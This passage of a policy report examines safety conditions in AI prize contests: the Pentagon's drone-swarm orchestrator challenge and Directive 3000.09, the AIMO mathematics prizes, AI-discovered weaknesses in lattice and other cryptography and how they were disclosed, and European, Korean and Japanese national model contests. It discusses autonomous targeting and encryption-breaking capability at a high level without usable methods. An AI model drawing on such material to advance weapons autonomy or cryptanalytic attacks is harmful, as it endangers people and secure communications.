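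DARPA did not say who won the 2023 dogfights, so outsiders cannot tell how much fighting ability the programs gave up by keeping their distance. The tests also relied on people in the cockpit, and the air force wants this technology partly for aircraft without one. Still, the tests show how a contest can do without safety conditions. The protections came from military test-flight rules, which would have applied whatever the tournament had rewarded. Heron's work had to meet those rules too. Shield AI, a drone software company, bought Heron in 2021 and was among the developers whose software flew the X-62A.

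### A $100 million prize for commanding swarms

Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its front-line units in 2025, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). Most need a trained person to steer them. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wants an "orchestrator", software that takes an order in ordinary speech or text, works out a plan and directs a mixed group of drones, boats and ground vehicles to carry it out.

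The Pentagon announced a contest for an autonomous vehicle orchestrator on January 13, 2026. In *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from commercial companies, named the navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group as its partners. The group is a Special Operations Command body that took over an earlier programme to buy drones in bulk. The three offered up to $100 million and expected to make several awards. Companies had 12 days to apply. The contest runs in sprints of increasing difficulty, and a company that fails one cannot enter the next.

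NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes a contest with five phases. The first involves only software, and live vehicles come later. The last phases cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and then "launch to termination". The Pentagon has not publicly explained the second phrase, but it presumably means everything from take-off to the destruction of a target. An official said when the contest was launched that the software would directly affect the "lethality" of the vehicles.

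The published terms on human control concern what the operator knows. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes the guidance to entrants, which warns that jamming or terrain may cut the link between operator and swarm. The software must keep working if the link is cut and show operators accurately what they can still reach, "preventing false assumptions of control". This is a useful safety condition because an officer who wrongly believes that a swarm can still receive a recall order may send it somewhere they otherwise would not. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the autonomous warfare group, said in the Defense Innovation Unit announcement that the human, "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why.

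Neither statement requires a person to approve each attack. One sample order in the guidance is for the vehicles to hold position "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A person gives that order, but if the link then fails, software has to determine what counts as a threat and how to respond.

The contest was supposed to take six months. On November 19, 2026, ten months after the launch, the department said only that it would publish the results when the contest was complete (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). It named no winners and did not say which phases the entrants had finished. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been building an organisation to use what the contest produces. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new office to manage unmanned systems (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026) and in September announced a command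 for fighting with them (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). By December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for that command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

### Limits that the companies set themselves

Several AI companies limited their own role in the contest more strictly than the published terms required. Most of what is known about this comes from unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg, because the Pentagon has not released the bids.

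| Company | Part in the contest | Limit it set |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partner in two successful bids | Translation of spoken commands only |
| Anthropic | Bid rejected | No autonomous targeting or weapons decisions; a person able to monitor and stop the system |
| Google | Selected, then withdrew | Took no further part |
| SpaceX and xAI | Successful joint bid | None reported |
| Palantir | Selected | None reported |

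Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targets. OpenAI's partners, including the vehicle software company Applied Intuition, would have to supply those functions without its models. SpaceX and xAI, by contrast, are working together on the whole project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Several defence officials also urged caution, telling Bloomberg that generative AI should translate orders and not control what the drones do.

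Limiting a language model to translating a commander's orders keeps it from choosing targets, but it can still make dangerous mistakes, such as misreporting which targets the commander meant. If the software drops the word "unless" from the order about Line Bravo, the swarm will do the wrong thing even if every later component works perfectly.

Anthropic bid while it was arguing with the Pentagon over the company's refusal to let its models run fully autonomous weapons. According to NDTV, it thought the contest did not conflict with that refusal because a person could still watch the swarm and stop it. It also proposed a joint research programme on developing and evaluating autonomous weapons safely. The Pentagon did not select the bid, and Bloomberg could not establish why. A few weeks later, Hegseth ordered the department to bar its contractors from doing business with Anthropic.

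Google had been selected for the Pentagon's drone swarm contest but told the government on February 11 that it was leaving. The official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, UAS Vision's repost of a Bloomberg report, says the decision followed an internal ethics review.

Opponents of safety conditions warn that strict rules will drive good entrants away. Yet Google, one of the world's strongest AI developers, left this contest when it had few published restrictions, apparently in part because of the contest's purpose. Clear limits on targeting might have kept Google in, though that is a guess. The contest went on without Google and Anthropic, so their caution had more effect on who built the software than on whether it was built. OpenAI's limit also depends on a policy that OpenAI could change, and a winning team could later replace OpenAI's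 model with another company's.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main Pentagon policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which, as Defense One notes, is a looser standard than direct human control. A commander might meet it by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release a swarm. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human "in the loop", though people often attribute that phrase to it.

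The directive is stricter about engineering. Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent.

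The 2023 text still appears to be in force. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the Pentagon's definitions because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

The directive covers design, development and testing as well as fielding, so being a prototype does not exempt a contest entry. But much of the swarm contest probably falls outside the strictest parts. The directive excludes unarmed vehicles, so it would not apply to software trials and most early flights. The first senior review comes before "formal development", and an experimental entry may not have reached that stage. The directive binds the department, not companies, so a firm that builds a targeting system at its own expense has no duty under it until the Pentagon adopts the system.

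A senior official promised in the swarm contest's launch notice that successful companies would "move immediately into follow-on contracts". If the product can choose its own targets, the first review should take place before formal development begins under those contracts, and moving immediately would leave little time for it.

A second gap concerns weapons that the directive calls semi-autonomous, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. These do not need the senior reviews. It can be hard to tell whether a swarm is semi-autonomous or autonomous. In a Pentagon experiment on January 8, 2026, one drone led three others in an attack on three simulated tanks. The narrator of the official video said that the leader drone would "identify what needs to be hit". But Auterion, the company whose software ran the swarm, told Breaking Defense that a human had designated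 the targets and left only the details to the AI. The swarm would be an autonomous weapon that needs two reviews if the narrator's description is correct, but would need none if Auterion's is.

### The argument for speed and the users' own safety

The swarm contest began four days after the Pentagon issued three memoranda that Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) says set a "wartime-speed" agenda. There is a serious case for hurrying. Rivals are working on the same systems. In 2021, China's military newspaper described fighter pilots training against an AI opponent and losing to it. An army that needs one operator per drone cannot match an enemy whose operators each direct dozens, and its soldiers will suffer for it. The Pentagon's previous effort, Replicator, was meant to buy thousands of drones quickly but missed its target date of August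 2025. On this view, the usual danger is that a useful weapon arrives too late, and any added review makes that more likely.

But weapon failures also kill soldiers. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries, which can identify and engage threats largely automatically, mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles. They shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that exercises had already revealed the problem with identifying friendly aircraft, but nobody had properly fixed it. In navy trials off California in 2025, a drone boat stalled and another ran into it. A swarm can fail in more ways than a single boat, and an enemy will look for those weaknesses.

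The speed argument supports short application forms, early money for small companies and quick decisions between phases. It is a much weaker reason to skip testing whether a swarm stops when an operator tells it to, or what it does after jamming cuts the link. Commanders need to know both before they can use the weapon, and the X-62A programme fitted that kind of testing into less than a year.

The Pentagon has since set an even tighter schedule. In July 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit opened another contest, worth up to $100 million, for uncrewed boats that carry attack drones. It is using the 1999 prize authority, which contains no safety terms. Each entry must include at least two drones that can strike a target and report the damage (Smith, 2026, *DIU Opens $100M Challenge for Drone-Carrying Unmanned Surface Vessels*). The unit has another $200 million for follow-on contracts and aims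 to have boats with forward forces within 120 days. It asks for mature boats and drones, so companies may have already done much of the testing, but they may not have tested the two together.

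## Prizes for mathematical reasoning

The main prizes for AI in mathematics come from private sponsors, so they make a useful comparison with the government contests. Mathematics prizes may need safety conditions even though a proof cannot physically injure anyone. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of classified and military networks to replace their encryption faster, after AI companies had reported mathematical weaknesses in systems that people use now.

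### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

In November 2023, the trading firm XTX Markets created a $10 million fund called the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad Prize, or AIMO. The firm wanted a public model that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where high school students write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. According to XTX Markets' *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*, $5 million goes to the first publicly shared model that performs at gold-medal standard in an AIMO-approved competition. The rest of the fund pays for progress prizes.

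A company that keeps its model private cannot win the AIMO Prize, because the open-source rule covers the trained model itself. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had a similar requirement but let finalists rely on private commercial models. The winners of AIMO's first two rounds, Numina and NVIDIA, published their models, code and training data.

XTX Markets runs the progress rounds on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. Each round had 50 problems with numerical answers, which a computer can mark. Numina, a non-profit group, won the 2024 round with 29 correct answers. It beat 1,160 other teams and received $131,072, according to XTX's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024). A team from the chipmaker NVIDIA won the next round with 34 and directed its $262,144 prize to charity, according to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*. More than 4,000 teams entered the third round,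 and by April 2026 the top score was 46. XTX designed the rounds to get harder, so the scores understate the improvement.

Entrants in the third round had one H100, a powerful NVIDIA processor, and five hours to solve all 50 problems, with no access to outside models. The computing limit keeps costs down and was not meant as a safety condition. If anything, it helps the winning methods spread, because anyone who can rent one H100 can run them, unlike the original systems from the AI Cyber Challenge.

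One entrant measured how much contestants were adding to the models they used. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes a system built on gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI had released for anyone to download. The system made eight attempts at each problem and took a vote among the answers, scoring an average of 39.3 over 21 runs. Nitarach then tried more than 20 variations, such as telling the model to work backwards or to start with small cases, and none reliably did better. Switching to a smaller OpenAI model lowered the score by about eight points. The contest's hosts found that the larger model, given 100 tries at each problem, solved about 49 of the 50 at least once. The leading score of 46 shows that a good team could still gain something, but most of the ability in an entry like Nitarach's came from OpenAI, which was not competing for the prize.

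Nobody appears to have won the $5 million grand prize, although a system with a published recipe has now reached the medal standard. NVIDIA entered a version of its Nemotron models in the 2026 IMO, and the official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for gold. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) puts the computing at about 1,464 GPU-hours for the six problems, or 244 per problem. A system that needs that much computing could not compete under the Kaggle limits. XTX's terms also require the result to come from an approved competition.

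The NVIDIA run also showed a problem with using AI to cut the cost of judging mathematics contests. The system's own checker approved its proofs for Problems 3 and 6, and so did a separate jury of AI models, but the human graders gave each proof one point out of seven.

AIMO has since moved towards human marking and stricter openness rules. In June 2026, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest in which experts grade proofs for six Olympiad-style problems. Entrants may build only on the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus model families, whose developers publish the training data as well as the models.

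### Closed models got there first

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six IMO problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both used general-purpose reasoning models, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025). Neither could have won AIMO's grand prize without making its model public. Closed models were already ahead in March 2025, when, according to Nitarach, commercial models with enough computing power solved all 50 problems from AIMO's second round and the best open entry solved 34.

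A year later, a model from RedNote, the Chinese social media company also known as Xiaohongshu, achieved a perfect score at the Olympiad, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал reports that Huawei also announced a perfect score. NVIDIA's gold came from the same Olympiad, so its published recipe reached the gold standard about 12 months after the closed models.

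By autumn 2026, AI was solving research problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Awan (2026) asks in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* whether that counts as an AI discovery, given the human research that came before it. *How OpenAI Beat Math*, by Palazzolo, reports that OpenAI released 722 papers with AI-written solutions in October. Then Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

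The Riemann hypothesis carried a much older private prize of $1 million from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The institute has not decided who should get the money, because it wrote its rules before AI could do such work, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news-tracking page. The prize was almost certainly not the main motive for companies that spend billions on computing.

Open models have not kept up with this research. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems. The best system solved nine. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, solved none, and the reviewers rated it below the leading closed model of December 2025. That implies that open models trail closed ones by at least ten months in research mathematics, compared with roughly four months on general AI benchmarks.

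AIMO therefore probably did little to advance the most capable models. The companies that reached gold first were ineligible unless they disclosed what they kept secret, and they had commercial reasons to build models that could reason. The prize more plausibly helped open models catch up. NVIDIA's team won the second round, and the company had an open recipe for Olympiad gold the following year. But NVIDIA also sells the processors that open models run on, so it might well have done this work without a prize. AIMO's clearest contribution is its winners' published work, which thousands of teams learned from.

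The frontier laboratories' results have created a different shortage, of mathematicians to review them. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, are providing $15 million for mathematicians to evaluate AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). That is one and a half times AIMO's whole fund. Open-source maintainers had the same difficulty reviewing AI-written flaw reports.

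### What there is to make safe

Answers to Olympiad problems are harmless, but the skills that produce them have other uses. NVIDIA used data and techniques from its winning AIMO entry to train Llama Nemotron Ultra, a general model. NVIDIA's *One Model Family, Two Gold-Level Results* (2026) describes reaching gold-medal level in both mathematics and programming with the same model family. The models were tuned for each subject, so this doesn't prove that training on mathematics alone improves programming, but it does suggest that much of the method carries over. Automated hacking depends on programming, so a sponsor who pays for better mathematical reasoning is probably also paying for slightly better hacking, though companies were already training their models to program.

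Reasoning that looks sound may also fail when a problem is altered. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate contest to study this, using AIMO's problems and top models. The organisers take a problem that a model has answered correctly and generate altered versions, for example by changing the lengths of a triangle's sides. Entrants predict whether the model will fail on most of the new versions, and they may examine its internal workings to do so. Random guessing would be right half the time, while two simple methods that the organisers tried reached about 58% and 69%. AIMO does not require its own entrants to pass such a test, but its sharing rule makes the contest possible, since outsiders cannot examine the internal workings of a closed model.

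The more serious danger is that advances in mathematics could expose secrets that encryption protects. Public-key encryption, which secures web browsing and messaging, relies on calculations that are easy to do and hard to undo. In the RSA system, for example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from a large enough product. Nobody has proved that this is impossible, either. Pimpale (2026) warned in September, in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, that AI might find the mathematics needed to break this kind of encryption.

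A weakness of this kind is harder to repair than a software flaw. The program may be working as designed, so a small patch won't help, and everyone who uses the method has to replace it. A spy can also record encrypted messages now and read them years later. The NSA believes adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose.

It can be hard to tell in advance which theorem will matter. OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic puzzles. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) notes that researchers then used that result to build slightly faster attacks on one family of encryption methods. A contest judge who saw only the original theorem might have had no reason to consult a cryptographer.

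### Disclosing an attack that nobody can run

In November 2026, Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a new attack on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, the sender hides a message by moving a point slightly off the grid. Someone with the key can easily find the nearest grid point, but as far as anyone knows, nobody else can. The US government chose two systems of this kind, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, as standards that should survive attacks by future quantum computers.

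Both standards build their lattices from repeated blocks with a special algebraic structure, and Anthropic's attack exploits that structure. If each block has size n, and the number of blocks k stays fixed, the quantum computing time grows roughly as

n^(c log n),

where c is a constant that depends on k. This is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected. With c equal to 1 and logarithms to base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the time from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ steps. Under exponential growth of the form 2ⁿ, it would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

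The attack is useless in practice for now. It gains most as n grows, but the standards keep n at 256 and add blocks for extra strength. With the real constants included, breaking even the smallest version would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks are much faster but still too slow to be practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, expects somebody to improve the new method soon but does not know whether it will ever threaten a real system.

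Anthropic sent drafts to the US government and independent cryptographers on November 16 and published the papers two weeks later, the same day the review group released its assessment. The secrecy in between caused some trouble, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). The Guardian reported that AI laboratories were holding back important findings about cryptography, and people spent a weekend speculating that a laboratory had broken the internet's encryption. Publication let experts explain how far the attack was from working.

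### Withholding the results that matter more

On December 2, the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The three bodies saw no immediate, widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods, including some widely used by websites and cryptocurrencies. The government had never approved these methods for such networks, and the NSA did not say that anyone had weakened them.

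Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to reveal. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

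The companies published an attack that nobody could use and held back results that might help an attacker. That distinction seems sensible, and they made it without a prize rule. But outsiders cannot check how serious the withheld weaknesses are, and they have to trust the recipient, the NSA. The agency protects American communications and also intercepts other people's, so it faces the same conflict as the Chinese ministries that receive early reports of software flaws. It publicly urged users to replace vulnerable systems, as a defender would, but that doesn't rule out other uses of the results.

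Secrecy may help only for a limited time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. A presidential order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange encryption keys, and until 2035 to finish the migration. If open models trail closed ones by about a year, as they did at the Olympiad, someone with a downloaded model might rediscover the weaknesses well before those deadlines. The gap may be longer in research mathematics.

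A sharing rule like AIMO's could become dangerous here. A sponsor can ask a winner to keep a theorem secret until people have replaced the encryption it affects, but if the rules also require the winner to publish the model that found it, anyone can use that model to look for the theorem. The risk is small while prize entries are solving Olympiad problems, but it would be much greater in a contest for original research.

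### Government money and the power to require a report

The US government pays for some of this work through an ordinary research programme, DARPA's Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath), announced in 2025. It funds teams chosen from written proposals rather than awarding a prize. The teams are meant to develop AI that can act as a mathematician's co-author, breaking large problems into smaller ones and proving them.

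DARPA could require each team, in its agreement, to report a threat to encryption before publishing it. XTX could put the same duty in its rules, but the duty would then apply to thousands of teams it has never met. XTX could withhold a prize from a winner that broke the rule, but it could do little to penalize a losing team.

### The argument for leaving mathematics alone

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that people can trust an encryption method only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. No country or small group of laboratories can keep mathematical discoveries to itself, so restraint by honest researchers would not stop an adversary from finding the same thing.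 Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the review group also welcomed AI research of this kind. It asked the laboratories to share more, including which systems they had failed to break and how hard they had tried.

Conditions on AIMO would also not have applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, which found the weaknesses with private models, outside any contest. Restricting the release of prize-winning models would have removed the main thing XTX was paying for and left mathematicians even more dependent on a few companies. First Proof has already raised the concern that the cost of computing could become a barrier to basic research.

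This is a strong case against limits on who may have an Olympiad-level model, but a much weaker one against a duty to warn. Goldwasser supports responsible disclosure, and in the lattice case it delayed publication by only two weeks. The duty would seldom apply, and a contestant might not recognise a dangerous result, but the rule would place almost no burden on everyone else.

A contestant who did recognise such a result would still need someone to tell. Anthropic could send its drafts to leading cryptographers and the US government. A student on Kaggle probably has no such contacts, and may not want to hand the result to an intelligence agency. A sponsor could help by naming a trusted group of cryptographers in the rules.

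## Government contests to build national AI models

The European Union and South Korea have held contests for general-purpose language models, which can do tasks as different as translating a letter and writing a program. A mathematics prize, by contrast, pays for one skill, even if that skill turns out to have other uses. Both the EU and South Korea mainly want to depend less on American and Chinese suppliers. Marchandon, in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*, mentions US export controls on Anthropic's models and Italian and Czech restrictions on the Chinese company DeepSeek. Japan's contest pays mostly for applications, but one of its themes is the risks of generative AI.

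These contests fit the definition of a prize only loosely. European judges chose among written proposals, and the main reward was computing time to build the proposed model. South Korea judges working models about every six months, but it also supplies the remaining teams with processors. Both sponsors can therefore still withhold computing resources after they pick a winner.

### Europe's two challenges

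The Large AI Grand Challenge took applications from November 2023 to January 2024. According to the European Commission's *The Large AI Grand Challenge is ongoing*, each winner had to train a language model from scratch with at least 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Only small and medium-sized companies based in the EU could apply. The Commission offered up to four winners €250,000 each and 2 million GPU hours (hours on a single AI processor) on one of two public supercomputers, LUMI in Finland or Leonardo in Italy.

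One AI open innovation competition drew 94 proposals. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* names the four winners: Lingua Custodia, which works on finance; Textgain, which analyses hate speech; and two translation companies, Unbabel and Tilde. A fifth company, Multiverse Computing, received funding and 800,000 hours on a Spanish supercomputer.

The winners had a year to build their models. After that, each company had to publish what it had learned or release its model under an open-source licence that ruled out commercial use. This rule was weaker than those of the AI Cyber Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, because a company could keep its model private and publish a paper instead. A non-commercial licence does little to prevent misuse, since a criminal can ignore it.

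The Commission also limited projects to civil applications, the only entry rule that bears on misuse. Otherwise, it asked applicants to show experience, justify the model and plan their computing time. Data Phoenix, a trade newsletter, reported that the organisers had promised from the start to give only responsible AI start-ups access to the supercomputers. But none of the Commission's four eligibility criteria covered responsibility or how to judge it. A month after applications closed, CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank, argued that a European model should be open source but warned that this raises the risk of misuse. It recommended giving priority to "secure open-source AI".

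The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, launched in February 2026, was much more ambitious. The European Commission wanted one model with at least 400 billion parameters that would outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. According to the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the winner would receive up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. EuroHPC runs Europe's shared supercomputers. Applicants had to be under EU control and to have already built models with more than 100 billion parameters. They also had to make the new model's architecture and weights (its trained parameters) public.

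In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. Its model will cover all 24 official EU languages, and Domyn's chief executive has promised to release it within a year. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is running a separate staged contest meant to create at least three European frontier AI laboratories.

### What the EU AI Act already requires

The Frontier challenge did include a legal condition. *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), from Cineca, the Italian computing centre that hosts Leonardo, lists "full alignment with the EU AI Act" among the requirements for the model. But the Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not it has won a prize.

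Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of new models to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

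The Act presumes a systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The contest set its minimum in parameters, which measure something else. A common estimate of the operations C needed for training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. If a model uses all 400 billion parameters every time, it crosses the threshold after about 4 trillion tokens. But the organisers asked for a modular design such as a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Motif 3, a Korean model of this kind, uses 13.2 billion of its 314 billion, or about 4%. A 400-billion-parameter model with the same proportion would need about 100 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. EUROPA's model could therefore meet the contest's minimum size and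 still fall below the point at which the law presumes a systemic risk, although the Commission can also designate smaller models.

The contest's openness rule further reduces the winner's legal duties. The Act exempts developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk level from preparing technical documents, but still requires a copyright policy and a training-data summary. A winner could therefore comply with the law and the contest's published terms without testing whether its model helps people break into computers or make weapons, and it could not recall the model after releasing it.

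The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* describes compliance as something applicants commit to. That commitment adds little to a duty they already have, unless the European Commission checks compliance before it provides the computing time or before the consortium publishes the model. The Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) discusses openness, languages and infrastructure but does not mention a safety evaluation.

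The first challenge came before the Act entered into force in August 2024, so this overlap did not arise. Its winners would also have stayed well below the amount of computation that the Act treats as a sign of systemic risk. Two million hours on Leonardo's processors, at 40% of their peak speed, amount to about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of that threshold.

### South Korea's elimination rounds

South Korea announced its Independent AI Foundation Model project, known as Dokpamo, in June 2025, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The Ministry of Science and ICT picked five consortia and planned to eliminate them in stages until two remained. The project's original goal was a model with 95% of the performance of the world's best.

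In the first round, which ended in January 2026, benchmarks counted for 40 of 100 points, evaluations by ten outside experts for 35 and by users for 25. Ten of the benchmark points came from a test by the National Information Society Agency (NIA). The test covered mathematics, knowledge and understanding of long texts, and assessed reliability and safety with help from South Korea's AI Safety Institute, according to DigitalToday.

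The ministry first eliminated NC AI, which had a low benchmark score. It had planned to drop only one team, but it also eliminated Naver Cloud, whose total score had put it in the top four, ruling that its model was not independent enough. Teams could use open-source designs but had to start from fresh weights and do all the training themselves. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reports that the problem with Naver Cloud's model was the weights of its encoder, a component that converts input such as images into a form the model can process.

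The ministry therefore already had a pass-or-fail condition, independence, that could override a good score. The experts checked it by reading each team's technical report and training logs. The ministry could have made safety a pass-or-fail condition too, but it chose to make safety one part of a benchmark.

South Korea's government then held an extra call and added Motif Technologies, a small company that developed Motif 3 in about six months, to the contest. Motif was eliminated in August 2026 even though it had the best score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international benchmark. *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) gives the full results, which the ministry published after Motif asked for them.

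| Team | International benchmark (25) | NIA benchmark, including safety (15) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif lost mainly because it got low marks from users, who were 49 AI start-up executives and 185 members of the public. Motif complained that users may have favoured famous companies if they knew who had made each model.

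Safety testing counted only slightly towards the scores. The NIA benchmark had eight areas, including "safety" and "social safety". If all eight counted equally, those two were worth a little under 4 of the 100 points. The best and worst teams were only 0.7 points apart on the whole benchmark, and even a perfect score on it would have left Motif 0.9 points behind LG. Safety may also have influenced the experts' scores. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that LG won credit for its attention to safe and trustworthy AI, and LG had the highest expert score.

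The tests may not have covered the dangers that worry safety evaluators most. Asia Economy's *Government* (2026) says the NIA benchmark judges performance, safety and reliability in the context of Korean language and culture. That is useful for a public chatbot, but a model that answers Korean users appropriately might still be able to help someone attack a power station. The ministry also agreed the scoring criteria with the teams before each round, so it would probably have to negotiate any stricter test with the companies that might fail it.

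South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, leaves much of this gap open. It took effect in January 2026, a week after the first elimination, and its special safety duties for very large models start at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the European threshold. The three surviving teams will each get about 1,000 of NVIDIA's B200 processors, which would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations if they ran for six months at 40% of peak speed. A model trained that way would be presumed a systemic risk in Europe but would be well below the Korean threshold, unless the team added a lot of its own computing power.

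### Japan's separate prize for safety

Japan paid for safety work directly through the GENIAC-PRIZE, run by the economy ministry (METI) and NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial research. The prize offered about ¥800 million in total across three areas, with awards in March 2026. One area was for AI agents that preserve factory workers' know-how or improve customer support, built with Japanese models where possible. Another was for tools that speed up government reviews, with patent examination as the test case.

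The third area was for finding and reducing the risks of generative AI. It had about ¥220 million, more than a quarter of the money, and a first prize of ¥70 million. Entrants had to propose a risk and a way to deal with it. According to a NEDO overview, the judges considered whether the evaluation method was valid and how widely useful the work might be. Across all the themes, the organisers chose 42 winners from more than 200 applications, according to a company announcement carried by Washinmura (2026).

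This arrangement avoids one of the main objections to safety conditions, because a small company building a customer-support agent doesn't have to pay for safety research. It also attracts people who want to work on safety. But it doesn't make the other winners safer unless they adopt the results. According to NEDO's overview, the judges assessed the agents on whether the agents changed how users worked, and assessed the patent tools on performance. The sponsors could have connected the themes by testing the winning agents with the winning safety methods.

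Japanese law adds little pressure. NEDO's official call for the safety theme refers to the government's 2024 guidelines for AI businesses, which are voluntary. The AI law that Japan passed in 2025 has no penalties for companies that build unsafe models.

### Duties, conditions and promises

The official language can make ordinary legal compliance look like a safety condition, so it helps to separate the two.

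| Contest | Duties from general law | Conditions the contest added | Promises with no test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI Grand Challenge | AI Act not yet in force when applications closed | Civil use only; training from scratch; a non-commercial release or published findings | Access only for "responsible" start-ups |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | AI Act, with testing duties if the model poses a systemic risk | EU control; open weights and architecture | "European values"; a "trustworthy" AI ecosystem |
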